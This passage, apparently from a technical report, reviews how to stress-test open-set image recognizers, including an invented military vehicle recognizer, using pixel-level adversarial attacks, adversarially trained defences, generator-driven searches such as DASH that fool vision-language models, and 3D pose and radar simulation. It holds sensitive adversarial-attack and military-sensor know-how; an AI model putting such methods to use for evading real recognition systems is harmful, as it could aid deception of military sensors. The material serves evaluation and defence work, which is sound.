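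They also attacked adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training, the best-known defence against mislabeling, adds PGD-altered images to the training data with their correct labels. Without it, attacks on a CIFAR-10 network succeeded every time. With it, attacks with a budget of 8/255 succeeded for only 22.9% of images of the known classes, but for 44.9% of ImageNet photographs, 54.9% of VOC12 photographs and 87.9% of noise images. An attack counted as successful if the network chose the target label, with no rejection threshold, though the successful noise images had an average confidence of 0.86. When the attack aimed for the least likely class instead of a random one, the success rate for noise images fell to 7.1%.

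Adversarial training makes a network's answers more stable near known images but does not constrain them elsewhere. Mathematical guarantees can have the same gap. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a digit classifier whose training method provides a provable limit on errors near images of digits. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, only 0.6% of attacks that started from digits succeeded, compared with 72.1% of those that started from ImageNet photographs. These results did not violate the guarantee, because it did not cover photographs. A buyer offered a "certified robust" recognizer should ask which images the certificate covers.

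### Familiarity scores

Enevoldsen and colleagues ran a similar test on a simpler detector, which accepts an image if its largest class score before the softmax, which they call a familiarity score, is high enough. They trained the network on 20 classes from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and took the unknown images from the other 180.

Before any attack, the AUROC was 0.83. The attacks altered only the unknown images, with a budget of 0.07, to raise the largest class score. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction of the gradient, cut the AUROC to 0.12. A search with many steps and the same budget cut it to 0.01, almost completely reversing the ranking. A test that uses only the single-step method, which is popular because it is quick, can miss much of the problem.

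Making unknown images look familiar, which causes false acceptances, was easier than making known images look unfamiliar. Many-step attacks on known images cut the AUROC to 0.06, but single-step attacks couldn't push the typical known image below the lowest 1% of the original scores. This makes sense because an attack can raise the maximum class score by raising just one score, but to lower the maximum it has to keep all 20 scores low.

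AUROC can also fail to reveal a successful attack. In another experiment, Enevoldsen and colleagues applied the same score-raising change to every image, known or unknown. All the scores rose together, so the ranking and the AUROC held up fairly well. But the median score was higher than 99% of the original scores. A fielded recognizer uses a threshold set in advance, so it would have accepted at least half of these images.

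### Training against the search

The obvious remedy is to train the recognizer on perturbed images of unknown objects. Sehwag and colleagues tried this on a small scale, adding a background class of 5,000 ImageNet images and training on perturbed copies of them. The success rate of attacks that started from ImageNet photographs fell from 44.9% to 7.4%.

ALOE, the method in Chen and colleagues' paper on robust detection, does this on a larger scale, using a huge collection of miscellaneous web images to stand in for the unknowns. At each training step, PGD alters the known images to increase the network's error and the web images to increase its confidence. The network then learns to label the altered known images correctly and to spread its confidence evenly across the known classes for the altered web images.

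On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on unaltered web images had an AUROC of 98.5%, which fell to 25.1% when the attack altered known and unknown images by at most 1/255. ALOE's AUROC fell only from 98.3% to 91.3%. ALOE correctly labelled 93.9% of images from known classes, compared with 94.1% for an ordinary network. But when the attack could alter images by up to 4/255, ALOE's AUROC fell to 75.5%, and at the threshold that accepted 95% of the altered known images, it also accepted 82.5% of the unknown ones.

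ALOE did far better with traffic signs, accepting under 1% of unknowns at 1/255 and 16% at 4/255. But those unknowns were mostly scenes and textures, which look nothing like road signs. A grain truck looks much more like a missile launcher than a texture looks like a road sign, so the CIFAR-10 results are probably the better guide for a vehicle recognizer, though neither may be a useful one.

The same researchers developed a related method, *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020). The network learns little from most web images because they are easy to reject, so ATOM selects the harder ones. Before each pass through the training data, it scores 400,000 web images and sorts them by how much they resemble known classes. In the CIFAR-10 version, it skips the most similar eighth and trains on the next 100,000, applying PGD to half of each batch. It also has an explicit "unknown" class instead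 of relying on an even split.

Chen and colleagues tested ATOM by altering only the unknown images, which is the right test for false acceptance. Under attack, ATOM's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.2% to 88.9%, and its false acceptance rate rose from 1.7% to 20.6%. For the detector trained on unaltered web images, the false acceptance rate rose from 3.7% to 99.9%. A buyer who saw only the results on clean images would have seen a difference of two percentage points between the detectors, when the difference under attack was 79 points.

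Both methods depend on their stand-in unknowns, much as an "other" class does, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues say that these seldom resemble the real unknowns closely enough for ALOE's approach to work. Web photographs are plentiful, but no comparable collection of radar images of miscellaneous vehicles exists, so a military developer would find either method harder to copy.

### Recent defences

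Progress since 2020 has been uneven. HALO penalizes a network for changing its output when PGD alters a known image or an outlier. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report that it beats the next best method by an average of 3.15 points of AUROC on clean images and 7.07 under attack.

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) presents SaGD, which uses adversarial training without any outlier images. SaGD arranges the known classes in two curved feature spaces, with extra steps to keep the training stable, and rejects an image that lies too far from its neighbours in the training set. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, which needs no retraining and can build on an existing recognizer's score. The table compares these two newer defences with ALOE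 on CIFAR-10, with FPR95 in the last two columns.

| Defence | Images perturbed | Budget | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked | Accepted, clean | Accepted, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE | known and unknown | 1/255 | 98.3% | 91.3% | 5.5% | 54.0% |
| ALOE | known and unknown | 4/255 | 98.3% | 75.5% | 5.5% | 82.5% |
| SaGD | known and unknown | 8/255 | 95.8% | 94.7% | 22.5% | 28.7% |
| ROSS | unknown only | 2/255 | 84.7% | 78.8% | 45.8% | 58.8% |
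| ROSS | unknown only | 8/255 | 84.7% | 54.3% | 45.8% | 88.1% |

SaGD may be further from solving the problem than its AUROCs suggest. It also kept an AUROC of 93.0% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks, but the attacks came from a general toolbox for fooling classifiers, and Li and colleagues don't describe adapting them to SaGD's distance score. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose under PGD, from 87.3% to 88.1%. If the attack had optimized that score and kept its best result, it couldn't have made unknown images look more unknown than they did at the start, so the rise suggests that it targeted something else.

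Both papers attacked ODIN on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, so its results help compare their attacks. ODIN's AUROC fell to 55.2% in the SaGD paper and to 5.6% in the ROSS paper, where the search targeted the rejection score and ran for 40 steps instead of 10. The test images differed, but SaGD's attacks also altered the known images, which should have made the attacks more damaging. SaGD may be a good defence, but its numbers shouldn't be compared directly with those for ROSS.

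ROSS works by adding random noise to the image 25 times and scoring each noisy copy. It takes the median of the scores, S_med, and their median absolute deviation, σ_med, which measures how much they vary. The idea is that scores are stable around known images and erratic around unknown ones. The final score is

S_ROSS = min(S₉₅, S_med) + max(0, S_med − S₉₅) × (1 + λ/σ_med)

where S₉₅ is the median score that 95% of known validation images exceed, and λ is 0.05. Suppose S₉₅ is 0.6 and two images both have a median of 0.8. If the first has a deviation of 0.01, its final score is 0.6 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.8. If the second has a deviation of 0.1, its final score is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.9. An image with a median below 0.6 gets no bonus and keeps its median as its score.

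Under this formula, an image's final score exceeds S₉₅ exactly when its median does. If a developer sets the threshold at S₉₅, the stability bonus therefore changes no decisions, and all of the protection comes from the median. The bonus affects decisions only at stricter thresholds.

The base score in the table, called GEN, measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the known classes. Without ROSS, an attack on unknown images with a budget of 8/255 cut its AUROC to 3.5%. ROSS raised that to 54.3%, a large improvement that still leaves the detector barely better than a coin toss. (The attacks mainly followed the gradient of GEN rather than of ROSS itself, so their strength is open to question.)

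Stronger noise gives more protection but lowers accuracy more on clean images. At a noise level of 0.025, ROSS had an AUROC of 91.2% on clean images and 18.9% on attacked ones. At 0.1, the setting in the table, it had 84.7% and 54.3%. At 0.25, it had 58.8% and 50.5%, so the recognizer was nearly useless in both conditions. No setting gave good results on both clean and attacked images.

### What a pixel budget means for a military sensor

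A pixel budget describes one kind of attacker fairly well, someone who can alter the digital image after the sensor has recorded it, for instance through a compromised data link. That attacker can change every pixel independently, as PGD does, but could probably do worse things with the same access, including replacing the whole image.

For most buyers, the budget is more useful as a measure of margin. Sehwag and colleagues use distance limits partly because the limits show how near the accepted images lie to ordinary unknown ones. In the invented example with 970 rejected images, testers could report how many the recognizer accepts after a search at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. If it accepts most of them at 1/255, very small changes are enough to reverse most of its rejections.

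But a small pixel distance poorly describes the changes that occur in front of a sensor. Moving a truck sideways by one pixel doesn't change the truck, but it may turn the pixels along its edge from nearly black to nearly white, a change about thirty times a budget of 0.03. Changes in viewing angle, sun or range have similar effects, so a recognizer that rejects the truck in every search at 8/255 could still accept it from another side. An enemy with paint or netting also can't adjust each pixel separately, so these searches don't show whether a physical change could have the same effect.

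The number 8/255 also has no special meaning for radar or thermal images. Researchers like it because people don't notice a change that small in a photograph. This matters if an analyst will check the image, but not if the system is fully automatic. The physical size of the change depends on how the software scales the image. Suppose a SAR image covers a 60-decibel range of echo power. If the scale from 0 to 1 is in decibels, a change of 8/255, or about 0.03, is 1.8 decibels, which is about half as much power again. If the scale is proportional to power, the same change is 30,000 times the faintest echo in the image and would make every shadow bright. Testers should therefore derive the budget from the sensor, for example from its calibration error, and state it in physical units.

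They can also search over changes that sensors produce. Chen and colleagues made 75 corrupted versions of each unknown image, using 15 common types of corruption at five levels of severity, and kept the one that looked most like a known class. This search needs no gradients and only 75 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, ATOM accepted 25.3% of the unknowns after the search, compared with 1.7% before it. On the harder CIFAR-100, it accepted 93.2% after the search but only 38.7% after the pixel-by-pixel attack, so its robustness within a pixel budget did not carry over to ordinary image faults. A radar programme would need its own list of faults, since these 15 types were designed for photographs.

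## Searching with generative models

An image generator lets testers search without starting from a photograph. They can generate a hundred different pictures of a combine harvester in a muddy field and run them all through the recognizer. The search can cover any image the generator can produce. That is a much larger set than the small changes to one photograph, but it leaves out most of the meaningless pixel patterns that a search from noise turns up.

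### From a code to an image

A generator turns a code, a list of numbers usually drawn at random, into an image, and different codes produce different images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator learns to produce images that a second network classifies as real, while the second network learns to tell generated images from real ones.

Most newer generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, describe how one of them, Stable Diffusion, draws a picture from a text description:

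1. Draw a random code z, which serves as a compressed image consisting entirely of noise.
2. Convert the description into a list of numbers, C, with a text encoder.
3. Use a network to estimate the noise in the compressed image, given C, and remove some of it.
4. Repeat step 3 until no noise is left.
5. Expand the result into pixels with a decoder.

If step 3 involves no further randomness, the same code and text always give the same image, x = G(z, C). The acceptance score S(G(z, C)) then depends only on the code and the text. Testers with white-box access can calculate how the score changes with each number in them, as PGD does with each pixel.

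A search over codes gives more natural results because it can't adjust pixels one at a time. A grey image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 values, and PGD can change each one separately. A GAN with a code of 100 numbers can reach only a 100-dimensional surface within that space, and training has placed that surface close to real images. Changing one number in the code may turn the harvester slightly or darken the sky, which alters thousands of pixels together.

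This doesn't guarantee realistic images. Diffusion models have much longer codes, and a search can still produce strange images if it pushes a code far from anything a random draw would produce.

### Generating and ranking

The simplest search doesn't optimize anything. Testers let the generator draw many unlisted objects and look at those the recognizer finds most familiar:

1. List objects outside the known classes, and write descriptions of each in different settings and from different angles.
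2. Generate several images per description, each from a new random code.
3. Discard any image in which a second model detects a known-class object.
4. Run the rest through the recognizer and sort them by S(x).
5. Inspect the top of the list, write new descriptions that vary the most successful ones, and repeat.

Sampling images from a generative model and testing each one requires only the recognizer's outputs, so a vendor can keep the recognizer's internals secret. This method also can't produce hidden perturbations tuned to the recognizer, because it doesn't use gradients to adjust the images. But it is inefficient because the recognizer easily rejects most of the images.

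*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) automates a similar loop. A language model edits a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly" by adding an object, an adjective or a background. A filter removes implausible captions, a generator draws the others, and an object detector confirms that each picture still contains a dragonfly. The program keeps the caption whose picture causes the largest error in one small network and edits it again, for up to three rounds. Classifiers lost about 45% of their accuracy on the resulting images, which were also hard for networks stronger than the one used in the search.

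These are tests of missed targets because the dragonfly stays in the picture. A search for false acceptances would instead require the detector to confirm that the known object is absent, and would rank pictures by S(x) rather than by the error on the correct label.

### Optimizing the code

Testers can also improve an image directly, by changing its code and text encoding to raise S(x). Since the search could succeed simply by drawing a real tank, it also needs a second model, whose confidence that a known-class object is present may be called D(x). A suitable quantity to minimize is

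L = −log S(x) − log(1 − D(x)), where x = G(z, C)

with S(x) on a scale from 0 to 1. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, use a loss of this form.

Suppose the starting image is a harvester with S = 0.2 and D = 0. Its loss is 1.61. If the search turns the harvester into a real tank, S may rise to 0.99, but D rises to 0.95 and the loss goes up to 3.01. If it instead finds a harvester that the recognizer accepts at 0.9 while D stays at 0, the loss falls to 0.11. The procedure is:

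1. Generate an image from a description and a random code.
2. Calculate S(x), D(x) and the loss.
3. Trace the gradient of the loss back through both models and the generator to the code and text encoding.
4. Change them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and generate the image again.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps and keep the image with the lowest loss.
6. Count it as a candidate error only if S(x) reaches τ and D(x) is below a strict limit.

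Each search step requires a complete new image, so DASH saves time by using a fast version of Stable Diffusion that removes all the noise in a single pass. The search takes 25 steps per final image, or 50 to 60 seconds on one data-centre processor. To keep the images natural, it also limits the size of each step and penalizes codes that no longer resemble random noise.

### Steering the generator

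A diffusion model removes noise gradually, so the recognizer can influence the picture while it is forming. This is called guidance, and it needs only one run of the generator per image:

1. Start from random noise and a description such as "combine harvester".
2. Estimate the noise and, from that, what the finished image would look like.
3. Run this estimate through the recognizer and calculate the gradient for the target class, for example "missile launcher".
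4. Remove some noise, and push the image slightly along that gradient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the image is finished.
6. Check the score and the absence of known-class objects, as before.

If xₜ is the noisy image, y the description and k the target class, the direction of each update is

∇ log p(xₜ | y) + s · ∇ log p(k | xₜ)

where the generator supplies the first term and the recognizer the second. With s = 0, the result is an ordinary harvester. The estimate in step 2 matters because recognizers haven't learned to classify half-finished, noisy images.

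Guidance has a serious problem: it can bring back the hidden perturbations that code searches were supposed to avoid. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) show in *NatADiff* that images made with and without an ordinary classifier's gradient can look almost the same, differing by a faint pixel pattern. They suggest that the generator does little to remove such patterns because they lie so close to natural images. A tester could easily mistake the result for a naturally confusing harvester. The tester could reveal the pattern by generating the image again from the same noise with s = 0 and subtracting one image from the other.

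NatADiff weakens the patterns by averaging the classifier's scores over transformed copies of the image, such as rotated and cropped ones. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions tends to lose its effect when the pixels move. Averaging alone didn't lead to naturally confusing images, so the method also steers toward a mixture of the true class and the target class. This works for studying mislabeling but is risky in a search for unknowns, because a mixture of a harvester and a missile launcher may contain a real launcher.

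One of the many variants, described in the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), alternates PGD steps with diffusion steps that pull the image back toward natural images.

### Two ideas from 2018

In 2018, Neal, Olson and colleagues, in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, used a code search to give a recognizer examples of unknowns to train on. They trained a GAN on the known classes, together with an encoder E that finds the code for a given image. Starting from a real image x, such as a house number, they looked for a code z that minimizes

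‖z − E(x)‖² + log(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ′))

where zᵢ′ is the recognizer's score for known class i on the generated image. The first part keeps the new image close to the original, and the second is small only if every class score is low. The result is a counterfactual image, something like a "3" altered until it is no longer any known digit. The recognizer then learned 6,400 such images as an extra "unknown" class. With six classes known and four unknown, the AUROC rose from 88.6% to 91.0% on house numbers, compared with a softmax threshold, but only from 67.7% to 69.9% on CIFAR-10.

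These images would make a poor test of the recognizer used to produce them, because the search selects images on which its class scores are already low. Testers instead need a search that starts from an unlisted object and raises the scores. Much of the later work also generates unknowns for training. For example, *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2021) trains the generator and the recognizer together, so that the generated images become more confusing as the recognizer improves.

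Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, came closer to a test. Their GAN could draw a requested digit, and they searched for input codes that produced images a classifier would read as a different digit. The loss had three parts: one favoured the wrong label, one kept the code near a random starting point so that the results would vary, and one required a separate classifier to recognize the requested digit. The detector in DASH has a similar role to that separate classifier, but it checks that the object is absent.

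Song and colleagues attacked two certified digit classifiers. One had a certificate guaranteeing that changing existing images by up to 0.1 per pixel would cause errors on at most 5.8% of them. All the new images from the code search fooled this classifier, and human raters agreed that 88.8% of them showed the requested digit. The other 11.2% weren't clearly errors, so the validity of generated images is a concern even for a task as easy as drawing digits.

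The errors in this experiment were swaps between known classes. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020) applied the same kind of search to false positives. DiG-IN later replaced the GAN with Stable Diffusion and looked for images on which two classifiers disagree as much as possible. One classifier was CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP labelled waffles as "waffle iron" and stone bridges as "steel arch bridge". Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein then found real photographs of waffles and stone bridges that caused the same errors, so the errors weren't limited to generated images.

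### DASH

DASH makes that last check the core of its method. It tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images, by asking "Can you see a leopard in this image?" when there isn't one, so a "yes" is equivalent to a false acceptance.

DASH has two search modes, a text mode called DASH-LLM and an optimized mode called DASH-OPT. In DASH-LLM, for each object, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might mislead an AI model, without mentioning the object. In DASH-OPT, the program generates an image from each of the same descriptions and optimizes it against the model under test, using the loss described above.

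Neither mode counts generated images as errors. They serve only as queries for real photographs:

1. For each description or generated image, retrieve the 20 most similar photographs from ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images.
2. Discard a photograph if an object detector gives the object a confidence above 0.1, which is a strict limit.
3. Keep those for which the model answers "yes".
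4. Retrieve 50 more photographs similar to each of these, leaving out near duplicates, and apply the same two filters.
5. Group the surviving photographs into clusters of similar scenes.

A hidden pixel pattern in a generated image is harmless because it can't carry over to a photograph taken years earlier. The clusters also separate isolated mistakes from repeatable ones.

Augustin and colleagues ran both modes for 380 objects on three models.

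| Model tested | Mode | Photographs found | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | text | 99,300 | 1,892 |
| PaliGemma | optimized | 221,700 | 3,895 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | text | 162,400 | 3,632 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | optimized | 252,000 | 4,632 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | text | 78,500 | 2,001 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | optimized | 133,800 | 3,229 |

The total is about 950,000, though the same photograph can count more than once. The method is designed to collect more images wherever it has already found an error, so these numbers aren't error rates. In a manually checked sample for PaliGemma, 5.2% of the photographs did contain the object and 7.8% were ambiguous.

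The optimized mode found more clusters than the text mode, including less predictable ones. For "dam", the text mode found waterfalls and stretches of water, which a person might have guessed. The optimized mode also found cartoon frogs, orange leaves, bare feet and a park bench. PaliGemma reported a sausage in pictures of baobab trees, but not in the most similar photographs from two curated collections, one of which has 1.7 million images. A large fixed sample of unknowns can therefore miss an error that a search finds. But at 50 seconds each, the 19,000 optimized queries for PaliGemma would take one processor about 11 days.

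Photographs that fooled one model fooled others at very different rates. On average, Llama 3.2 answered "yes" to 11% of the images found with other models, Qwen2-VL to 18% or 19% depending on its size, and the most easily fooled model, which used CLIP to process images, to 60%. An otherwise identical model that used SigLIP instead answered "yes" to 43%, but it also recognized fewer of the objects that were really there (77% against 83%). So part of its advantage came from answering "yes" less often in general, much as if it had a higher threshold.

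For testers without access to the fielded recognizer, DASH gives little evidence that a stand-in with the same image-processing component will best predict its errors. Images found with PaliGemma, which uses SigLIP, fooled the CLIP version of the receiving model more often than the SigLIP version. The receiving model's tendency to answer yes seems to have mattered more than its similarity to the model searched.

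*GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster search that keeps the generated images as its results. The search starts from a real photograph and optimizes a numerical summary of it, with penalties for moving far from the original or toward the text description of the absent object. A diffusion model generates the image only after this optimization. In one example, a banana's stem came to resemble the edge of a knife, and several models reported a knife.

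GHOST succeeded on 2,816 of 9,423 photographs (29.9%) with the model Qwen2.5-VL. When Yazdan Parast and colleagues ran DASH's optimized mode on the same model, it found only 42 suitable photographs in a collection of 118,000. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to DASH, which was designed for a far larger collection. The two results also measure different things, and a buyer should want to know both. GHOST's result shows how easily a search can create a misleading image, while DASH's gives some idea of how rarely such images occur on their own.

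The images made for Qwen2.5-VL also fooled GPT-4o 66.5% of the time. About 14% of human votes on these images marked the object as visible, so the two models may have agreed in some cases because it was actually there.

### Generated unknowns in 2026

The newest papers contain most of the parts of a test for false acceptances but tend to use them for other purposes. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion to create unknown objects for street scenes, then trains a detector on them. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) steers a generator toward images that a classifier is likely to get wrong, but that classifier detects AI-generated pictures, and the images are again used for training. Sivakumar and colleagues use their search for evaluation but keep the known object in the image. A programme that wants generated unknowns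 for an acceptance test will probably have to assemble the procedure itself.

### Farm machines and missile launchers

Suppose testers apply these methods to the invented ten-class vehicle recognizer, which has a threshold of 0.80. All the numbers here are invented too.

They list 40 farm and construction machines, describe each in 25 settings and generate 10 images per description, for a total of 10,000. The second model flags 400 images as possibly containing a military vehicle. The recognizer accepts 96 (1%) of the other 9,600. Most of these show mobile cranes from the side with the boom lowered, which the recognizer labels as missile launchers. They find this plausible weakness in an afternoon, using ranking alone.

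The recognizer accepts none of the 250 combine harvesters, which score at most 0.35. The testers take the 50 highest-scoring harvesters and optimize their codes, which takes less than an hour at DASH's speed. Twelve now score above 0.80, and no known-class object is detected in them. In nine of the twelve, the pipe that unloads the grain lies flat along the roof, where a launcher would carry its missile.

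The testers now suspect the pipe, but optimization may also have added something invisible to the images. So they write a new description, "combine harvester with its unloading pipe folded back, seen from the side", and generate 200 images from fresh random codes without using the recognizer to guide the process. If the recognizer then accepts 30 of them, the pipe (or something that comes with it) is probably the cause. If it accepts none, the twelve earlier successes depended on details of their codes, and the finding is much less relevant to the field.

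Finally, they look for real photographs of harvesters with folded pipes, as DASH would. The recognizer's outputs on those photographs would be better evidence for deciding whether to field it than its outputs on any number of generated images.

### Limits of the generator and the checker

A search can find only objects that the generator can produce. *GOOD* (2025), which uses guidance to make unknowns for training, acknowledges that the generator's learned distribution may limit their diversity. Text-to-image models learn from captioned web images, so their training data presumably includes many tractors but few pictures of an obscure sugar-beet harvester or a locally modified truck. When prompted for one of these, a generator may produce a more common machine instead. Step 3 of the ranking procedure should therefore check that the requested object is present, as well as that known-class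 objects are absent.

If the second model sees a military vehicle that isn't there, it discards a genuine false acceptance. This is especially likely when it shares the recognizer's confusions. Detectors differ greatly in how often they report objects that aren't there. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) found that, on forest images without people, GLIP reported about 21 people per image at a threshold of 0.25, whereas OWLv2 reported none before the researchers adapted it to the task.

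A detector may also miss the difference that matters. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested three detectors on 452 pairs of images. One image in each pair lacked an essential part of the object, and none of the detectors gave a usable signal that the part was missing. If a missile launcher shares its chassis with a cargo truck, the launch tubes may be the only feature that separates a known class from an unknown one. An off-the-shelf detector may then be unable to check whether the generated images are valid, in which case people have to check them.

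Radar and infrared are harder still. A general text-to-image model may imitate the look of a SAR image, but its training doesn't require the echoes to match the vehicle's shape. A developer could instead train a generator on real sensor data. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this for a system that identifies drones by their radio signals. It trains a GAN to simulate signals from unknown drones, keeps the generated samples that the recognizer misclassifies, and retrains the recognizer's final layer on them.

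This works less well for testing. A generator trained only on the ten known vehicles has no information about how a harvester reflects radar. Training it on harvesters would require radar images of them, which testers could add directly to the holdout sample. The generator might still be useful for filling in missing angles and backgrounds, but it can't supply the first example of a new machine. Rendering from an explicit 3D model is more promising for that.

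*Out-of-distribution AI-generated image detection with zero-phase deconvolution for residual whitening* (2026) notes that image generators leave a large variety of noise fingerprints. These are absent from the real sensor images used to train a recognizer, so they could raise its acceptance score whatever the picture shows, or lower it and hide a real weakness.

Testers can measure the effect by comparing how often the recognizer accepts generated and real photographs of the same ordinary machines, matched for angle and background. If it accepts 1% of the generated tractors and 0.1% of the real ones, the fingerprints may cause most of the errors on generated images. Testers can also repeat the search with a different generator, because errors that depend on the first generator's fingerprint should mostly disappear.

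## Searching over scenes, sensors and physical objects

With a simulator, testers can set the exact angle from which an object is seen. Small pixel changes can't show a truck from a new angle, and an image generator can do so only with loose control over the angle. In the simulator, testers load a 3D model of an unlisted object and search over physical properties such as its pose, surface material and distance from the sensor, as well as the lighting and background.

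Testers also know what each image shows. If the 3D model is a combine harvester, every rendering shows a combine harvester, so testers don't need a second model to check the image for a missile launcher. They still have to find out whether the real sensor would record anything like the rendering.

### The search loop

1. Choose a 3D model of an object outside the known classes, and set a range for each quantity the search may vary. For example, allow any heading and distances of 1 to 5 km, but only upright poses.
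2. Pick a scene within those ranges and render it as the sensor would see it.
3. Run the recognizer on the image and record S(x).
4. Let an optimizer propose the next scene from the scores so far.
5. Repeat until the budget of renderings runs out, and keep every scene that reaches τ, not just the best one.

If w is the list of scene settings and R is the renderer, the search looks for the w that maximizes the score S(R(w)). A pose takes only six numbers, three for position and three for rotation, whereas a small grey image has tens of thousands of pixel values. With so few numbers, testers can also plot the score against heading to see whether the recognizer accepts the harvester across a 40-degree sector or only at one angle.

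The ranges in step 1 matter as much as the optimizer. If they are too wide, the search may give a very high score to a scene that is irrelevant to buyers, such as a harvester hanging upside down in the air.

### Strange poses of familiar objects

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) ran an early and influential search of this kind in *Strike (with) a Pose*. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 most realistic, of which 20 were vehicles and the rest were street objects such as traffic lights. All 30 belonged to ImageNet classes, so the errors they found came from confusing one known class with another, not from false acceptances, though the search loop is the same for both kinds of error.

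To check the renderer, they first tested Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, on renderings from 36 ordinary viewpoints per object. It labelled 83.2% of them correctly, compared with 77.5% of real ImageNet photographs. They then drew positions and rotations at random, and for the median object the network labelled 3.09% of the renderings correctly.

That number isn't an error rate for real roads, because the random poses included overturned fire trucks and distant objects only a few pixels across. The network did best when the object was close to the camera. Alcorn and colleagues also found that accuracy barely depended on the lighting, but it was so low at all three brightness levels that poor lighting could hardly have lowered it further.

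Their sensitivity test is more useful to a tester. They started from poses the network labelled correctly and changed one setting at a time, trying 100 random values. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees of pitch, 9 of roll or 10 of yaw, or a sideways shift of 2 pixels. A holdout sample with one photograph every 30 degrees could easily miss errors like these.

The wrong labels usually had low confidence (a median of 0.21, compared with 0.41 for correct ones), so a rejection threshold would have removed many of them. But errors with confidence above 0.7 occurred throughout the range of poses. They covered 797 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with a median of 240 different wrong labels per object, although the search never altered an object's shape or colours.

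Alcorn and colleagues then showed two other networks the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence. AlexNet mislabelled 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.4%. AlexNet's error rate is little evidence of transfer, because it also mislabelled 99.67% of random poses in another of their experiments. AlexNet chose the same wrong label as Inception-v3 only 10.1% of the time, and ResNet-50 did so 27.7% of the time. These same-label rates are the relevant ones for testers who use a stand-in model to find objects that the fielded recognizer will accept as missile launchers.

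Retraining AlexNet on the renderings helped little with objects outside the training set. Its error on random poses of the training objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but its error on seven other objects from the same classes fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. A developer who trains a recognizer to reject one make of harvester from every angle should therefore test it on another make.

### Averaging over viewing conditions

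A drone flying past a harvester may see any one view of it for less than a second. Testers therefore need to find objects and settings that the recognizer accepts from many viewpoints. They can separate the settings that belong to the scene, written w, from the viewing conditions v, such as heading, distance and sensor noise, and maximize the average score over N conditions:

(1/N) × Σ S(R(w, vₙ))

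Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and testers render a harvester from 36 headings. With its unloading pipe extended, it scores 0.99 from one heading and 0.10 from the other 35, for an average of 0.12. With the pipe folded, it scores 0.85 from 30 headings and 0.10 from six, for an average of 0.73. A search for the single highest score would choose the extended pipe, but the folded pipe is the more serious problem because the harvester exceeds the threshold from 30 headings instead of one.

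The average can also mislead, because a machine that scores 0.79 from every heading has a higher average than either, yet the recognizer always rejects it. Testers should also report the share of views in which the score reaches τ, computed on views that the optimizer didn't use, because the optimized scene may work only at the 36 headings used in the search.

Researchers have used averaging for surface textures as well as poses. Alcorn and colleagues cite work by Athalye and others, who designed the texture of a 3D object so that a network mislabelled it from a wide range of camera positions. The main drawback of averaging is the extra rendering, because each proposed scene must be rendered N times instead of once.

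### What changes for radar

A small change in viewing angle can alter a truck's appearance much more in a SAR image than in a photograph. A flat metal side that faces the radar returns a very bright echo, but turning the truck a few degrees can send most of that echo elsewhere. Two or three surfaces that meet at right angles send the echo back toward the radar over a much wider range of angles. The side facing away returns little. Zhou and colleagues also list geometric distortion and speckle, the grain in SAR images, among the reasons that methods built for photographs can't be applied directly to SAR.

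Speckle arises because each pixel adds up echoes from many small reflecting points, which can reinforce or cancel one another. MSTAR's radar worked at 9.6 GHz, a wavelength of about 31 mm. If one point moves 8 mm closer to the radar, the round trip shortens by 16 mm, about half a wavelength, so an echo that had reinforced its neighbours now cancels them. No 3D model of a harvester is accurate to a few millimetres everywhere, so a simulator can imitate the general character of the speckle but not its exact pattern. Testers should average over several random patterns, or the optimizer may find an input that the recognizer accepts only because of one particular pattern.

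Simulators also need data on how each material reflects radar waves, and such data are scarce. People find SAR images hard to interpret, so an analyst's opinion that a simulated harvester "looks right" is weaker evidence than it would be for a photograph.

### The SAIPAS study

*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) is the closest recent work to a scene search for radar. It studies how corner reflectors, passive metal objects that return a strong echo, could make a recognizer mislabel a vehicle from any direction. It simulates only the reflectors' echoes and adds them to MSTAR's measured images of ten vehicle types. This is a sensible way to work around the lack of material data, but it requires measured images of the vehicle.

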